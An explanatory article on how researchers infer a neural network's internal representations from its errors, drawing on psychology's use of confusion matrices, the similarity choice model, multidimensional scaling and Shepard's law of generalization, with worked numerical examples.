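# Reading a neural network's internal representations from its errors

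## What does it mean to read a network from its errors?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights, and no programmer decides what the numbers between input and output represent. Researchers have to work that out afterwards, and one way is to study the network's mistakes. A network that often mistakes cats for dogs, but almost never for chickens, may store cats and dogs in a similar way. Reading a network from its errors means collecting many such mistakes and inferring from their pattern which properties of the input the network encodes and which inputs it stores as similar. Much of the reasoning comes from psychology, where researchers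 have used confusions to study human perception since the 1950s.

### A small classifier

Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, introduces classification with a model that sorts four-pixel grey images into cats, chickens and dogs. The textbook's model computes scores directly from the pixels, but suppose we add a layer of two units in between. Each unit takes its own weighted sum of the four pixel values and outputs zero if the sum is negative. An image of a chicken might then produce the numbers 1 and 2. These are its activations, the numbers a network computes at a layer while processing one input, and they place the image at a point on a plane.

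A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, often as a direction in activation space. If the first unit's activation grows with the brightness of the top two pixels, that brightness is a feature and the first axis is its direction. A representation is the way activations encode something about the input that later layers can use. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), however, in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, apply the word to the whole table of activations, with one row per input.

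The last layer turns the activations into logits, one raw score for each possible answer. The cat logit might be half the first activation plus half the second, minus 0.5, which comes to 1.0 for the chicken image. Let the chicken and dog logits, with weights of their own, come to 2.2 and 0.3, the values in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation*. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum:

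p(chicken) = exp(2.2) / (exp(1.0) + exp(2.2) + exp(0.3)) = 9.03 / 13.09 = 0.69

Cat receives 0.21 and dog 0.10, so the classifier's answer is "chicken". After 100 images of each animal, the answers fill a confusion matrix, a table whose entry in row i and column j is how often item i received answer j. With invented counts it might look like this:

| Image shown | "cat" | "chicken" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
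| Cat | 80 | 4 | 16 |
| Chicken | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Dog | 22 | 3 | 75 |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal. Of the 55 errors, 38 mistake a cat for a dog or a dog for a cat. This is not enough to conclude that cats and dogs lie close together on the plane of activations, because the table doesn't show which images were misclassified. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) object in *Beyond accuracy* that confusion matrices pool single trials. The 16 cats classified as dogs could all be images with the same odd lighting, and the count would be the same.

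### Four kinds of behavioural data

Wrong answers are the simplest kind of evidence. For example, if a language model outputs 77 for 23 + 44, the position of the wrong digit may be a clue to how the model stores numbers.

The probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers provide more detail than error counts. The classifier got the chicken image right, so the image adds nothing to the error counts, but it gave cat twice the probability of dog. Klabunde and colleagues call the answers "hard predictions" and the probabilities "soft predictions".

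Researchers collect similarity judgements by asking a model directly which words are related. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models a cue word with 16 candidates and asked for the two most closely related to the cue. They used 313 candidate sets for each cue, so that every other word in a vocabulary of 5,000 nouns came up once. They also ran a free-association task, in which the model received only the cue and produced five words of its own. They repeated this task 126 times per cue.

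Only wrong answers and the probabilities given to them are errors in the strict sense, because an error requires a correct answer. "Leash", for example, is not a wrong reply to "dog". Psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, makes a related distinction. In *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013) describe a "pigeon test", which asks whether rewards alone could teach a pigeon the task. They also warn that having a correct answer is not enough to make the data a clean measure of what an observer can tell apart. In one of their experiments, people judged whether a blob sat above or below the line between two others. When the same people answered "up" whenever they were unsure, their answers shifted but their precision stayed the same, which shows that some errors come from a habit of answering.

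Other methods examine the activations directly. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. An intervention changes activations to test whether the output changes as predicted. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, for example, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) swapped internal states to find the layers at which a swap shifts the answer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds activations from a large dictionary of learned directions, using only a few for each input, in the hope that each direction matches one feature. Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by correlating their tables of pairwise similarities, so the systems need not have the same number of units. All of these methods rely on assumptions. *Representation biases* (2025) questions the neuroscientific form of a common one, that a signal which explains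 much of the variance in neural activity is therefore important to the computation.

### What a difference in response proves

In 1960 the physiologist Giles Brindley asked what people's reports of their sensations could prove about the nervous system, and found only one sufficiently rigorous general rule. If two stimuli send physically indistinguishable signals from the sense organs to the brain, the reported sensations must also be indistinguishable. The vision scientist Davida Teller called statements that tie a physical state to a perception "linking propositions". Her 1984 paper on their logic appears in Noe and Thompson's *Vision and Mind* (2002). Brindley's rule implies that different sensations require different states, but it allows different states to produce the same sensation.

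The rule holds for a network because later layers compute from the activations they receive. If two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, everything after that layer is identical too. A reliable difference in response therefore proves that the activations differ at every layer that forms the only route to the output. The rule fits brains less well. Movshon (2013), in *Three comments on Teller's "bridge locus"*, points out that Teller's scheme assumes a chain of stages, whereas at least two thirds of the possible connections between visual areas of the cortex exist, and signals run through them in parallel and in loops. A feedforward network is a chain by construction, but in a language model "the state" has to include the activations at every position in the text, since later layers draw on all of them.

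The word "reliable" matters because of noise. The same stimulus never affects a nervous system in exactly the same way twice, so a rule about identical states might never apply. Teller, who credits Horace Barlow and others with this objection, replaces identity with statistical identity over many trials. A trained network usually lacks that kind of noise, but language models often sample their answers from the softmax probabilities. A single changed answer is then weak evidence, and researchers have to compare frequencies over many samples or the probabilities themselves.

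*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that under standard training, two different prompts almost surely lead to different activations at the last position. Billions of comparisons across six models found no collision. Since exact matches are so unlikely, the useful question is how close two states can be before the rest of the network fails to separate them. If the later computation can magnify a distance by at most a factor L, then states a distance δ apart give outputs at most Lδ apart, so outputs that differ by C need states at least C/L apart. *TIDE* (2026) uses a bound of this kind to show that a feed-forward layer cannot separate certain pairs of poorly trained tokens (words or pieces of words) without disturbing other inputs. Numerals were among the worst cases in the one-billion-parameter Llama model it examined. Rounding,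 which the injectivity proof does not cover, sets another limit. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) describes long inputs that differ only in a repeated last token and whose final states are too close together for the computer's number format to distinguish.

### Why the converse fails

A difference in a network's internal representations may never reach its output. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested six vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. Zhang blurred the part of each image that the question was about and selected 83 cases in which the blur hardly changed the answer probabilities of one model, Qwen3-VL. In these cases, probes on the six models' vision encoders, the parts that turn an image into activations, still distinguished blurred from clean images with an accuracy of 0.72 to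 0.79, where guessing would give 0.5. But the most probable answer token changed in only 6% to 11% of the cases for the five models that played no part in the selection. It changed in 2% for Qwen3-VL, where a low figure follows from how Zhang chose the cases.

Zhou and colleagues traced a similar gap layer by layer in three models. The evidence needed for the right answer was readable in intermediate layers but had little effect on the output until the last ones. *Inside-Out* (2025) found a similar gap for facts when it compared ways of ranking candidate answers to factual questions in three language models. A score computed from the models' internal states measured more knowledge than any score based on outputs, by a relative average of 40%. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the information, because the information may be present without reaching the output.

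This is awkward for anyone who wants to draw a map from confusions, because the map needs a loose form of the converse: things that often receive the same response have similar states. Teller denies that this is logically necessary, but thinks it may be indispensable to visual science. The stricter converse, from equal sensations to equal states, has worked well. Some lights of different wavelength composition look exactly alike, which led to the idea that the eye has only a few kinds of colour receptor, each of which loses information about wavelength. Teller proposed using the converse until someone found a counterexample, while allowing that two signals may become indistinguishable at any stage up to the one that directly underlies perception. Zhang's blurred images are compatible with that version, since the difference is present in the encoder but has lost most of its effect by the output.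 However, this version means that a confusion doesn't show where in the network the two inputs became indistinguishable.

### Forward prediction and inverse inference

Forward prediction means predicting a network's errors from its known internal geometry. For example, a researcher measures the distances between activations and predicts that the network will confuse the nearest pairs most often. Inverse inference means inferring an unknown internal geometry from the errors. It needs a rule that links errors to geometry, such as the similarity choice model from psychology, in which the chance of an answer depends on a bias towards that answer and on the similarity between the item shown and the item the answer names.

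Predicting a network's errors from its geometry does not show that the geometry can be inferred from the errors, because other geometries may predict the same errors. In the small classifier, suppose a typical cat has the activations (4, 3), a dog (4, 1) and a chicken (1, 2). Cat and dog are 2 apart and cat and chicken 3.2, so the nearest pair is also the pair that the classifier confuses most. Now suppose we multiply everything that feeds the second unit by ten and divide the weights that lead out of it by ten. The chicken moves to (1, 20), and its cat logit is 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 − 0.5 = 1.0, as before. The logits, probabilities and errors stay the same for every possible image, so the confusion matrix and the map drawn from it do not change. But the cat is now at (4, 30) and the dog at (4, 10), 20 apart, while the cat is only 10.4 from the chicken, so the map is wrong about which animals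 lie closest.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom goes in two-layer linear networks. Any invertible linear transformation of the hidden activations leaves the network's output unchanged if the outgoing weights undo it. For a task that assigns items to places in a hierarchy, they found weights that solved it perfectly while the items' hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant. But among solutions with the smallest possible weights, the training data completely determine the pairwise similarities between activations, and networks that are robust to noise in their weights also need representations that reflect the task. Inverse inference may therefore work if training has produced one of these kinds of solution, but the errors alone can't show whether it has.

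Comparisons between two networks have the same asymmetry. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves, under its own definitions, that similar representations guarantee similar performance on every task derived from the input, whereas networks with similar outputs may have discarded different irrelevant details. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which return the same sorted list by different steps. They treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

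### Why a network is a good test case

It is hard to go further than this with human subjects, because nobody can read the internal state behind a person's answer and compare it with the map. In a language model, as Schiekiera and colleagues stress, researchers can observe both the behaviour and the internal states. They can draw a map from responses alone, compute the actual similarities at each layer, and correlate the two. They can then intervene on the model to test whether the distances on the map matter to the output. Data are also plentiful, and the same study collected more than 17.5 million trials. Researchers can even build networks with a known geometry, like the rescaled classifier, and check whether a method recovers it.

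The check depends mainly on the choice of layer and similarity measure. Straight-line distance gives opposite results for the two versions of the small classifier, although they compute the same function. A measure that ignored the stretching of axes would treat their geometries as equal. Klabunde and colleagues list six groups of changes that a measure may be built to ignore, from reordering the units to applying any invertible linear transformation combined with a shift. When a map drawn from errors doesn't match the activations, either the map or the measure can be at fault, and often only an intervention can show which.

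## How did psychologists map perception from confusions?

Psychologists developed this method by studying people. Listeners rarely mishear clear speech, so experimenters had to degrade the signal until errors were common, then collect enough of them to fill a table.

### Consonants in noise

Miller and Nicely (1955), in *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, studied 16 consonants that make up almost three quarters of the consonants in normal speech. Five women took turns as talker. One read out 200 syllables such as "pa" and "ta" while the other four wrote down what they heard, guessing if necessary. Miller and Nicely ran the test under 17 conditions, some with noise of varying strength and others with a filter that removed high or low frequencies. Each condition produced 4,000 answers, about 250 per consonant.

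The usual score in such tests was the percentage of correct answers, which treats all errors alike. A smaller experiment with six consonants and strong noise shows what that score leaves out. Rows give the consonant spoken and columns the answer, as a percentage of all answers to that consonant:

| | p | t | k | b | d | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 37.0 | 18.4 | 36.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
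| t | 25.0 | 34.1 | 34.8 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| k | 27.3 | 28.4 | 39.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| b | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 67.8 | 14.1 | 8.1 |
| d | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 12.5 | 53.2 | 31.1 |
| g | 1.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 47.7 | 30.5 |

Of the 2,000 answers, 44% are correct. If we also accept any confusion among p, t and k, or among b, d and g, the score rises to 94%. The listeners often misidentified the consonant, but they nearly always heard whether the talker's vocal cords were vibrating. Phoneticians call this vibration voicing, and it separates b from p.

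For the full set, Miller and Nicely used five properties: voicing, nasality (air escapes through the nose, as in m), affrication (friction noise, as in f), duration (s, z and two similar sounds last longer) and place (where the mouth narrows). For each one they merged the 16 consonants into groups, such as voiced and voiceless, and computed the information that the answers carried about the group:

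T = Σ p_ij log₂( p_ij / (p_i p_j) )

Here p_ij is the share of trials in which a sound from group i received an answer from group j, and p_i and p_j are the overall shares of that group of sounds and that group of answers. T is zero when the answers have nothing to do with the sounds. Dividing it by the largest possible value gives these percentages:

| Speech relative to noise | Voicing | Nasality | Affrication | Duration | Place |
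|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 dB | 52% | 49% | 7% | 11% | 4% |
| −6 dB | 81% | 73% | 28% | 31% | 16% |
| 0 dB | 95% | 91% | 62% | 60% | 37% |
| +6 dB | 96% | 100% | 78% | 78% | 55% |

Miller and Nicely concluded that listeners perceive the five features almost independently, as if each had its own channel. If so, the information in the channels should add up to the total, after correcting for overlap between the features (every nasal is voiced, for example). By their figures, the corrected sum is 15% below the measured total at −12 dB and 4% below it at +6 dB, so the approximation is less accurate where errors are most common.

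Miller and Nicely also tested their account by using it to make a new prediction. A filter that removes everything above 1,000 cycles per second eliminates nearly all information about place and duration, leaving only five groups of consonants that listeners can tell apart. They rewrote whole passages with one consonant per group, using t for every p, t and k, for example. The result sounded like a strong dialect or a speech defect when heard clearly, but the same as normal speech when heard through the filter. They reported this as a demonstration, without counts, but it is better evidence than the table alone because it tested the features on something new.

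However, the five features came from phonetics. The analysis measures how well each proposed feature survives the noise, so it could not have found a feature that nobody had proposed. The results also depend on how the experimenter produces the errors. When the filter removed low frequencies instead of high ones, the errors scattered almost at random. In *50 Years Late*, Lovitt and Allen repeated part of the noise experiment in 2005 and found significantly different amounts of information for each feature.

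### Morse code and remembered letters

In a 1957 experiment, Ernst Rothkopf played pairs of Morse code signals to 598 people who did not know the code and asked whether the two signals were the same. He used the 36 signals for the letters and digits, each made of one to five beeps. *Morse Code Confusions Stimuli Properties*, a description of the data, lists short beeps at 0.05 seconds, long beeps at 0.15 and the silences between beeps at 0.05. The letter E, a single short beep, therefore lasts 0.05 seconds, while the digit 0 lasts 0.95. The resulting table records how often people answered "same" to each pair, rather than how often they misnamed a signal.

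Errors can also point to a code that the input does not suggest. In 1964, Conrad asked people to recall letters they had seen, and found that they tended to replace a letter with one that sounds like it. Their errors resembled the confusions other people made when they heard letters spoken in noise. Conrad took care to separate errors of memory from errors of perception, since misread letters would have told him nothing about memory. The natural interpretation is that people store the letters by sound even when they see them. A map of these errors would describe the stored code and show little about how the letters look.

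### The similarity choice model

A raw confusion count mixes two things, how alike the items are and how fond people are of each answer. Shepard (1957), in *Stimulus and Response Generalization*, proposed a model that separates them. He assumed that people confuse stimuli and confuse responses independently of each other, and that the probability of each kind of confusion falls exponentially with distance in a psychological space. In 1963 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce gave the model the form that became standard, in which each answer has a single response bias:

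p(j|i) = b_j s_ij / Σ_k b_k s_ik

Here p(j|i) is the probability of answer j to item i, b_j is the bias towards answer j, and s_ij is the similarity of items i and j. Similarity is symmetric, so s_ij = s_ji, and each item has similarity 1 to itself. The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities for item i add up to 1.

To recover the similarities from data, write p_ij for p(j|i) and Z_i for the denominator in row i. Then multiply the two confusion probabilities for a pair and divide by the two probabilities of a correct answer:

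p_ij p_ji / (p_ii p_jj) = (b_j s_ij / Z_i)(b_i s_ij / Z_j) / [(b_i / Z_i)(b_j / Z_j)] = s_ij²

The biases and denominators cancel. Taking the square root gives the estimate, and Shepard's exponential assumption turns it into a distance:

s_ij = √( p_ij p_ji / (p_ii p_jj) )  and  d_ij = −ln s_ij

Suppose there are three items with biases 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and similarities s₁₂ = 0.5, s₁₃ = 0.1 and s₂₃ = 0.2. For item 1 the products of bias and similarity are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.025. They add up to 0.65, and dividing by that sum gives the first row of the matrix:

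| Item shown | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.769 | 0.192 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.714 |

People call item 2 "1" in 45.5% of trials but call item 1 "2" in only 19.2%. The whole difference comes from the bias towards answer 1, and the formula removes it:

s₁₂ = √( 0.192 × 0.455 / (0.769 × 0.455) ) = 0.5

The other two similarities are also recovered as 0.1 and 0.2. The distances are 0.693 between items 1 and 2, 1.609 between 2 and 3, and 2.303 between 1 and 3. Apart from rounding error, the first two add up to the third, so the items lie on a line with item 2 in the middle. Averaging the two confusion probabilities for each pair, without correcting for bias, would give distances of 1.13, 2.15 and 2.40. Those distances form a triangle, so a researcher might look for a second dimension that does not exist.

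The same formula works on Miller and Nicely's six consonants, and it would give the same result on raw counts because the row totals cancel. When the talker said g, listeners wrote "d" in 47.7% of trials and "g" in only 30.5%. When she said d, they wrote "d" in 53.2% and "g" in 31.1%. The formula gives d and g a similarity of 0.96, and explains the imbalance by a bias 1.6 times as strong for "d" as for "g". The similarity of p and b is only 0.08. These similarities convert to distances of 0.04 and 2.47, so voicing separates p and b far more than place of articulation separates d and g.

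Real data create two practical problems. If people never confuse two items, the estimated similarity is zero and the distance is infinite, so the method needs plenty of errors. If they give the right answer less often than the wrong one, the similarity can exceed 1, which makes the distance negative.

The model can also be wrong. It implies that for any three items the confusions multiply to the same number in either direction around the loop:

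p₁₂ p₂₃ p₃₁ = p₁₃ p₃₂ p₂₁

This condition, called quasi-symmetry, allows biases but no other source of asymmetry. For p, t and k in the table above, one product is 48% larger than the other, a difference of about one and a half standard errors, which could be chance. De Soete (1984), in *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data*, tested the model's assumptions on ten published confusion matrices and found systematic violations of quasi-symmetry. The square-root formula returns symmetric similarities even when quasi-symmetry fails, so a researcher who skips the test will not see the failure in the map.

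### From distances to a map

Three distances are easy to draw by hand. For more items, researchers use multidimensional scaling, which places items as points so that the distances between them match the measured dissimilarities. The oldest version, which Warren Torgerson published in 1952, is metric, meaning that it treats each dissimilarity as a distance. It squares the distances, subtracts the mean of each row and each column, adds back the overall mean and multiplies by −½. If the distances are exact, the result is a table of the inner products of the points' coordinates, measured from their common centre. Multiplying each of the table's eigenvectors (the directions that it only stretches) by the square root of its eigenvalue (the amount of stretching) gives the coordinates. In the three-item example, the points lie on a line, so only one eigenvalue differs from zero, and the coordinates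 are −1.00, −0.31 and 1.30.

Measured dissimilarities rarely fit any arrangement of points exactly. In the consonant table, the formula puts p and t about 0.5 apart, but p is only 0.20 from k, and k is only 0.16 from t. No three points can have these distances, because the route from p to t through k would be shorter than the direct one. The discrepancy is about one standard error, so sampling noise could explain it. Later versions of metric scaling handle such conflicts by searching for the arrangement that minimizes the squared differences between the map distances and the measured ones.

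Non-metric scaling drops the assumption that the sizes of the dissimilarities mean anything. Shepard introduced it in 1962, while he was at Bell Labs, and his colleague Joseph Kruskal improved it in 1964. It uses only their order: if people confuse A with B more than C with D, then A and B should be closer together on the map. The program starts from a rough arrangement and alternates between two steps. With the points held still, it finds the rising function f that brings the dissimilarities δ_ij closest to the current distances d_ij. It then holds f still and moves the points to reduce the remaining misfit, which Kruskal called stress:

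stress = √( Σ (f(δ_ij) − d_ij)² / Σ d_ij² )

Without the denominator, the program could reach zero by piling all the points on one spot.

The order of the distances between items, without their sizes, can produce a map with definite distances if there are enough items. Three are too few, since countless triangles share the same order of sides. But the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of coordinates. The 36 Morse signals form 630 pairs, while a flat map of them has only 72 coordinates, so the comparisons tightly limit where the points can go. When Shepard scaled Rothkopf's data in 1963, two dimensions gave an arrangement that he could interpret. The signals ran from short to long in one direction and from mostly short beeps to mostly long beeps in another. The program produced this arrangement without either property as input, which was an advance on Miller and Nicely's analysis.

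Shepard still had to recognise the properties himself. Rotating, reflecting or shifting a map leaves every distance unchanged, so the axes a program prints are arbitrary. Researchers usually look for a direction along which some known property of the items changes steadily. They also have to choose the number of dimensions. Adding dimensions normally lowers the stress, but the extra ones may only fit noise. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) used four dimensions, the smallest number for which stress fell below 0.2 in all of its data sets. By convention, a fit with stress above 0.2 is considered poor.

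### How similarity falls with distance

Non-metric scaling assumes only that similarity falls as distance grows, so researchers can use its maps to find the shape of that decline. In 1987 Shepard plotted measures of similarity against distances on such maps for a wide range of stimuli, including circles of different sizes, speech sounds, Morse signals, and colours seen by people and by pigeons. The points lay close to an exponential curve in every case. He proposed as a universal law that the probability that a response learned for one stimulus carries over to another decays exponentially with the distance between them in psychological space.

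He also had an argument for why this should be so, which *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) summarises. Suppose a bird eats a worm and finds it good. Somewhere in the bird's psychological space is a region of things that are good to eat. It contains this worm, but the bird does not know the region's location, size or shape. How likely is a slightly different worm to be in the region too?

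In one dimension the calculation is short. Let the region have length u, and let every position that includes the first worm be equally likely. A second worm at distance d then falls inside with probability 1 − d/u if d is less than u, and otherwise with probability zero. The bird doesn't know u, so it averages over the lengths it considers possible, with density p(u):

g(d) = ∫ from d to ∞ of p(u) (1 − d/u) du

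If p(u) = μ²u e^(−μu), where μ is a constant that sets the typical length, the integral is exactly e^(−μd). Other densities give other curves, but the second derivative of g is always p(d)/d, which is never negative. So whatever the bird believes about the length of the region, the curve never becomes steeper as distance grows. This shape therefore requires weaker assumptions than the exact exponential does.

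The argument is about animals that can tell two things apart but do not know whether they have the same consequence. When people confuse things in noise, however, they fail to tell them apart. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, make this distinction and point to many identification experiments in which confusion follows a Gaussian curve, e^(−d²), which is flat near zero and then drops quickly. They think the two findings may be compatible, with the Gaussian arising where perception is the limiting factor and the exponential where it is not.

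The choice of curve changes the map. With exponential decay, the three items in the worked example, whose similarities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, lie on a line. Gaussian decay replaces each distance with its square root, giving 0.83, 1.27 and 1.52, which are the sides of a right-angled triangle. The same confusion matrix therefore gives one dimension or two, depending on an assumption that three items are too few to test. With many items, non-metric scaling largely avoids the problem because both curves put the pairs in the same order.

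Most of the early evidence for the law came from small sets of simple stimuli. Marjieh and colleagues tested it on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each, with 605,019 judgements. Some participants rated how similar two pictures were. Others judged how likely it was that the second animal had a certain enzyme, given that the first one had it. The researchers converted the enzyme judgements into similarities using the square-root formula above. In a few cases, people had rated an animal as less likely to share an enzyme with itself than with another animal, so the researchers set all self-similarities to 1.

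For the similarity ratings, the exponential curve explained 85% of the variance for animals, 58% for fruits and 65% for vegetables, compared with 78%, 44% and 51% for a straight line. But a quadratic curve with the same number of adjustable parameters did almost as well, at 85%, 56% and 63%. For the enzyme judgements, all the curves did worse, and the straight line came within about two percentage points of the exponential. The results are good evidence that similarity drops steeply at first and then levels off, but much weaker evidence that the curve is exactly exponential.

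In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), participants agreed on ways to describe certain abstract shapes and later extended those descriptions to shapes they had not discussed. They did so more when the shapes looked alike, and the relation was again curved. A quadratic function predicted the data slightly better than an exponential, and a straight line did worst. The study suggests that the shapes were ambiguous enough to weaken the exponential pattern.

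### Features instead of a space

A space suits properties that vary by degrees, such as the length of a Morse signal. Voicing, at least in Miller and Nicely's scheme, is either present or absent. Shepard and Phipps Arabie published a method for properties of this kind in 1979, called additive clustering. It assumes that two items are similar to the extent that they share features:

s_ij = Σ_k w_k f_ik f_jk + c

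Here f_ik is 1 if item i has feature k and 0 otherwise, w_k is the feature's weight, and c is a constant that all pairs share. Suppose "voiceless" has weight 0.5 and covers p, t and k, while "made with the lips" has weight 0.2 and covers p and b. With c at zero, p and t have similarity 0.5, p and b have 0.2, and t and b have 0. The program receives only the similarities and has to find both the groups and the weights. Unlike an ordinary tree of categories, the method can represent groups that partly overlap, as these two do at p.

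Shepard and Arabie applied their clustering method to judgements of how similar the digits from 0 to 9 are. The groups it found included 2, 4 and 8; 3, 6 and 9; and sets of neighbouring numbers. A flat map can easily show that 8 is close to 9, but it has trouble also showing that 8 belongs with 2 and 4. The search for groups is hard because there are so many possible subsets: 65,536 for sixteen consonants. With enough groups, the method could fit any table, including its noise, so the researcher has to limit their number.

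A good fit does not prove that people store a list of features, because any solution of this kind also defines a set of points in space. Each item has one coordinate per feature, equal to √w_k if the item has the feature and zero if it doesn't. The squared distance between two points is then the total weight of the features that only one of the items has. The points may need many more than two dimensions, but they contain the same information as the feature list. Researchers choose between features and a space mainly by which describes the data more simply.

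### A test with a known arrangement

With consonants and Morse signals, nobody knew beforehand what the right map was. In work first published in 1996, Florin Cutzu and Shimon Edelman used stimuli whose correct map they had chosen themselves. They used a computer to draw three-dimensional, animal-like shapes, each controlled by a set of numerical parameters. They chose the parameter values so that the shapes formed a regular pattern on a plane within the space of all possible shapes. Participants could not see this pattern. From response times and error rates, Cutzu and Edelman computed how similar each pair of shapes seemed to be, then applied non-metric scaling to these similarities.

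*Representation of Object Similarity in Human Vision* (Cutzu and Edelman, 1997) reports that participants' responses reproduced the planned patterns in three kinds of task: judging similarity, matching a shape to one seen shortly before, and recalling shapes from long-term memory. The responses preserved a flat pattern that the experimenters had chosen within a 70-dimensional space of shapes. *Representation of objective similarity among three-dimensional shapes in the monkey* extends the result to a macaque, which matched 28 images showing seven such shapes from four viewpoints each.

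Cutzu and Edelman, however, knew how the stimuli were arranged, but not how the participants represented that arrangement mentally. Their success shows that a pattern can stay intact through the whole chain, from shape through perception and response to the finished map. If the pattern had not been recovered, they could not have told whether perception or the scaling had distorted it. The recovered map also does not settle how the brain stores the shapes. Cutzu and Edelman point out that the result is possible if the visual system encodes each shape by its similarity to several reference shapes, in which case the two planned dimensions need not exist anywhere as separate quantities.

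In 2001 another group came closer to a direct check by recording from single cells in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a region that responds to complex shapes. They computed maps from the cells' responses and from behaviour, and both placed the shapes in the planned order. The exact distances in both deviated consistently from the plan, which suggests that such maps show the order of similarities more reliably than their size.

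## What can go wrong with such a map?

Cutzu and Edelman recovered a pattern they had planned, which is the best case. Other psychologists found ways a map can fit the confusions well but still misdescribe the people who produced them. The same problems arise with networks, sometimes in a different form.

### Asymmetry

The distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, so a map cannot show that a resembles b more than b resembles a. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human similarity judgments are often asymmetric in this way. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the second group seeing each pair in the opposite order from the first. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first.

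Tversky proposed to replace distances with a comparison of features, which he called the contrast model:

S(a,b) = θ f(A∩B) − α f(A−B) − β f(B−A)

A and B are the sets of features of a and b, f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. People judging how similar a is to b focus on a, so Tversky expected α to be larger than β. For example, the block letter E has every stroke of F and one more. That extra stroke lowers the similarity of F to E by β times its salience, and the similarity of E to F by α times its salience. With α larger than β, F is more similar to E than E is to F.

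Asymmetric confusions were already familiar from identification experiments, but researchers usually attributed them to response bias. To rule that out, Tversky and Yoav Cohen flashed pairs of block letters on a noisy screen and asked 32 people only whether the two were the same. One letter in each pair was a standard that the participants knew in advance. They wrongly answered "same" in 17.1% of trials when the standard contained the other letter and in 12.4% when the other letter contained the standard. A general tendency to answer "same" would raise both figures. Tversky found a similar effect in Rothkopf's Morse data. Of 555 comparisons between signals of different length, 336 drew more "same" answers when the shorter signal came first, and 181 drew more when the longer one did.

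These results rule out a plain map, but not a map with a bias for each item. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, describes a model of this kind that Eric Holman proposed in 1979 and Robert Nosofsky developed in 1991. In its multiplicative form, the score for the ordered pair i, j is r_i c_j s_ij, where s_ij is symmetric and r and c are item biases. Multiplying the scores around a loop of three items includes the same biases in either direction, so quasi-symmetry still holds. When Johannesson fitted this model to the Morse data, the average relative error was 5.8%, compared with 17.4% for a table that averaged the two directions. Nosofsky also described cases that item biases cannot explain, which the test for quasi-symmetry can help find.

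The word "bias" can mislead. Luce's bias is a tendency to give an answer, whereas Tversky's prominence is a property of how people perceive the item, and the same number can stand for either. In a classifier, part of the bias is easy to locate, because the last layer adds a constant to each logit. Raising one constant by ln 2 doubles the odds of that answer against every other, whatever the image. But fitting the choice model can also produce a bias that does not exist in the network. Suppose that activations lie along a line, with cat images centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2 and dog images centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the network divides them halfway, at 1.5. It then misclassifies 23% of the cats as dogs and 7% of the dogs as cats. The fitted model has a bias twice as strong towards "dog", although the error rates differ because the cat images are more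 varied.

### Noise and the shape of the decay

An exchange between 1986 and 1988 showed how confusions could follow a Gaussian curve even if Shepard's exponential law is right. Nosofsky had asked people to identify stimuli that were very hard to tell apart. A Gaussian curve fitted their confusions, and straight-line distance fitted better than city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each dimension. Shepard's theory predicted city-block distance for dimensions that people can attend to separately, such as size and tilt. Shepard (1986), in *Discrimination and Generalization in Identification and Classification*, suggested that after long training with such similar stimuli, people's confusions reflected noise in their perception more than the way they generalize.

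Ennis, Palen and Mullen (1988), in *A Multidimensional Stochastic Theory of Similarity*, worked out the mathematics. They assumed that a stimulus produces a slightly different point each time it appears, drawn from a normal distribution around an average position. On each trial, similarity can fall exponentially with the distance between two of these momentary points, but the experimenter sees only the average over many trials. In one dimension, suppose that the difference between the two points varies with a standard deviation of 1. The averages are then:

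| Distance between average positions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity without noise | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.018 |
| Average similarity with noise | 0.523 | 0.405 | 0.204 | 0.081 | 0.030 |

Without noise, every step multiplies the similarity by 0.37. With noise, the first step multiplies it by 0.77 and the last by 0.37, so the curve is nearly flat at the start, like a Gaussian, and becomes exponential only further out.

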